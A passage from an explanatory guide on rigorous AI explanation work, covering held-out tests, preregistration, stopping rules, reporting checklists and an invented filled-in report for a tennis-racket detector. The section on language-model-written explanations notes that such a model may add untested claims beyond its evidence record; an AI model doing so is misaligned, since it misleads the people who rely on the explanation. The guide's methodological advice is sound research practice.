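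A team can also search through models instead of explanations. *X Hacking* (2024) describes how models with about the same accuracy can have different explanations, so someone who trains enough of them may find one whose explanation supports a conclusion they already favour. The name comes from p-hacking, where researchers try many analyses of the same data and report only the statistically significant results.

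The simplest protection is to hold some data back for one final test. If all ten explanations are false, there is a 40% chance that at least one still passes the first round of testing. The one the team puts forward has a 5% chance of passing again on the held-back data, so the chance of ending with a false explanation is 0.40 × 0.05, or 2%. The held-back data are good for only one test, so if the explanation fails and the team revises it, the next final test needs new data.

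It also helps to write down predictions, and what would count as a pass, before the final test. For each model it studied, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) set six predictions, each with a numerical pass mark, before computing any result on the held-back data. The researchers saved these in a version-control system, which records every change. Each prediction had one chance to pass, and the paper also reports the ones that failed.

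A log of rejected explanations lets readers judge how hard the team had to search. The agents that Khan and colleagues tested on circuits keep such notes as they work. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) kept every version of its plan in full and reported the outcomes of all 14 original predictions, of which seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) has a separate category for predictions it couldn't fairly score because a measurement or intervention had not worked properly, so a broken test counts as neither a success nor a failure. The team also trained extra models for a later replication and has not yet looked at their results.

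*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that low cost makes these precautions more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many versions researchers can try. Some people disagree and see little point in the precautions when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The paper asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried first, and whether the results shaped their final hypotheses. Its argument is convincing for explanations as well, because at $1 to $2 per investigation, a team could try 100 explanations of a language model's response for no more than $200.

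A team can still look for ideas however it likes in data it hasn't held back, as long as it labels the results as exploratory.

### When to stop

The team needs to know only enough to make the decision in the original question. It can stop when every explanation that still fits the evidence leads to the same decision. It should also stop when it reaches a limit on time or money it set at the start, and report that the question is still open.

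The tennis racket team will retrain its detector if the share of rackets that depend on the player is above 5%. Its first 400 photographs gave 2.5%, from 40 misses without the player and 30 with repainted background. To see whether this is precise enough, let b be the number of rackets missed only without the player, c the number missed only with the repainted background, and n the number of photographs. The 95% interval is roughly

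(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the detector missed 20 rackets in both versions. Then b is 20 and c is 10, and the interval runs from about −0.2% to 5.2%. The team can't stop yet, because the interval includes values on both sides of 5%. At the same rates, 1,000 photographs would give an interval of about 0.8% to 4.2%, which would settle the decision. The team should choose the number of photographs in advance. If it checked the interval after every batch and stopped as soon as the result was clear, each check would add another chance of reaching a wrong conclusion.

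Some ambiguity doesn't matter to the decision. Someone who only wants to monitor the toy network's behaviour can stop investigating while three circuits still fit, because either component, A or B, reveals what the output will be. Preventing the behaviour requires more investigation, because removing A alone would leave B to produce it.

Stopping before the main test can also be right. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) describes a stage that ended before its planned causal experiments because the results had not passed a strict test of the model's behaviour. If a model can't reliably do a task, there may be no mechanism to explain.

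### What a report must contain

Three sets of reporting rules from 2026 differ in scope. In July, Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution. Moshkovitz and colleagues wrote a five-point checklist for papers about explanation in general. In May, Lin and Liu proposed five disclosure rules for causal claims about a network's internal workings.

| What to report | Sarpong and Commey | Moshkovitz and colleagues | Lin and Liu |
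|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reader | The model, input and output, but not the reader | A precise aim, the intended users and a real application | Whether the claim is causal |
| Quantity and method | Features, baseline, treatment of unknown features, sampling and mathematical guarantees | A definition precise enough to test | The method that supports the causal claim |
| Assumptions | Known ways the method can fail in this setting | None required | A numbered list, with reasons to believe each one |
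| Evidence that it is true | A check against random weights or labels, a faithfulness score and a stability score | A claim that an experiment could refute, and a faithfulness test that suits the aim | For each assumption, a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it |
| Evidence that it is useful | None required | A test with users in the intended setting, or a validated substitute | None required |
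| Rejected explanations | None required | None required | None required |
| When to check again | None required | None required | None required |

A good report needs to cover every row of the table, because each set of rules omits something important. None includes the number of explanations the researchers tried before the one they report. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly fills this gap by recommending that researchers state which alternatives they could not rule out and how well the best explanation fits.

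Sarpong and Commey use a sample report for a credit-risk model to show how short a report can be. They identify the output as the probability of default, list 14 features, and use 1,000 past records as the baseline. They also warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the scores may understate their joint effect. A specialist could reproduce the calculation from this sample, but it omits who wants the explanation and what they will do with it.

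Lin and Liu apply their rules to the 2022 circuit for indirect object identification. Under the rules, the abstract would have said that the paper made a causal claim based on activation patching. A separate section would have listed the usual assumptions of activation patching, plus the assumption that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Because the circuit was incomplete by the researchers' own tests, they would also have had to explain how much of their claim still held without the assumption that the circuit includes every pathway.

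Authors may fill such sections with standard phrases. Lin and Liu accept this risk and want reviewers to look for real assumptions and ways to refute them. Readers learn very little from a limitation that would fit any paper, such as "correlated features may affect the results". The sample credit report avoids this by naming the two features and giving their correlation.

### When a language model writes the explanation

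A language model can make technical results readable, but it can also add untested claims. To prevent this, *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) proposes that a language model writing up an explanation use only claims that are already on record with evidence behind them. For each claim, the record gives its source, the operation that produced it, any earlier claims it depends on, and its scope, assumptions and limitations. Any new claim must be recorded as a candidate and supported by the data, the model being explained or further analysis before it can be used. If a claim needed to answer the question has no evidence, the record marks it as unresolved.

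Suppose the bank's record shows that the applicant with 58 points lost 20 points for income and 10 for her balance, compared with an average applicant. A language model drafts this letter: "Your income was the main reason for our decision, and a higher income would get you a loan next time." The record supports the first claim if the letter also explains that she is being compared with an average applicant. The record doesn't cover the second claim, but running the scoring rule shows that $10,000 more income would bring her to only 68 points, and $20,000 more would bring her to the required 78. The bank can therefore tell her that it would have approved this application if her income had been $20,000 higher. It can't tell her what would happen next time, because it may have changed its model by then.

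The writer can adapt an explanation for a different reader by selecting other claims from the record or wording them more simply, but the evidence stays the same. A follow-up question may need new evidence, so it starts another round of analysis.

Zhong shows that several existing methods fit this framework but doesn't test whether using it makes explanations more accurate or easier to understand. A language model can also break the rule, so someone still has to compare each sentence with the record. In the survival-game experiment, explanations became much more accurate when the agent tested its claims before answering, which is some reason to think the effort is worthwhile.

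### When to check again

An explanation describes a particular model on a particular range of inputs, so a change to either can make it out of date. Retraining calls for the most work, since the team should recompute the explanation and repeat the tests of whether it is true. Unchanged accuracy is no evidence that the old explanation still holds, because equally accurate models can rely on different features.

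New data can change the explanation of a decision even if the model and the application stay the same. Suppose the average income of the bank's applicants falls from $70,000 to $55,000, while their average balance stays at $9,000. Compared with the new average, the applicant with 58 points loses only five points for income and still loses ten for her balance, so her balance is now the main reason for the refusal. An update to the explanation software can have a similar effect if it changes the default baseline or the treatment of unknown features.

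A new group of users may misread the explanation or want to know something else, even though the existing evidence about the model is as accurate as before. The team should find out what decision these users face, then repeat the reading quiz and the test of usefulness with them.

### A filled-in report

This example completes the tennis racket case with invented results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
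| Question | The data scientist responsible for the detector must decide whether to release it or retrain it first. How often does it find a racket only because a player is there? |
| Scope | The current version of the detector, on test photographs that show both a racket and a player |
| Quantity | The share of rackets missed after an editor removes the player, minus the share missed after the editor repaints an equally large piece of background |
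| Final test | 1,000 held-back photographs, each with one racket that the detector had found |
| Written beforehand | Retrain if the share is above 5%. The team predicted a share below 5%. |
| Result | The detector missed 48 rackets only without the player, 24 only with the repainted background, and 51 in both versions. The share is 2.4%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 4.1%. |
| Main assumption | Removing a player damages a photograph as much as repainting the background does, which caused 75 misses. If the damage from removing players caused fewer than 49 of the 99 misses without them, the share would be above 5% and the decision would change. |
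| Rejected explanation | "The detector finds 10% of rackets only because of the player." The team based this on its first 400 photographs, then found that repainting the background alone caused 30 misses. |
| Still unknown | Whether the detector relies on the court or the net, and why it misses more rackets in photographs without players |
| Decision | Release the detector |
| Usefulness | The result settled the release decision. The team has not tested the report on other readers. |
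| Check again if | The team retrains the detector, the photographs start to come from a new source, or someone wants to use the report for a different decision |
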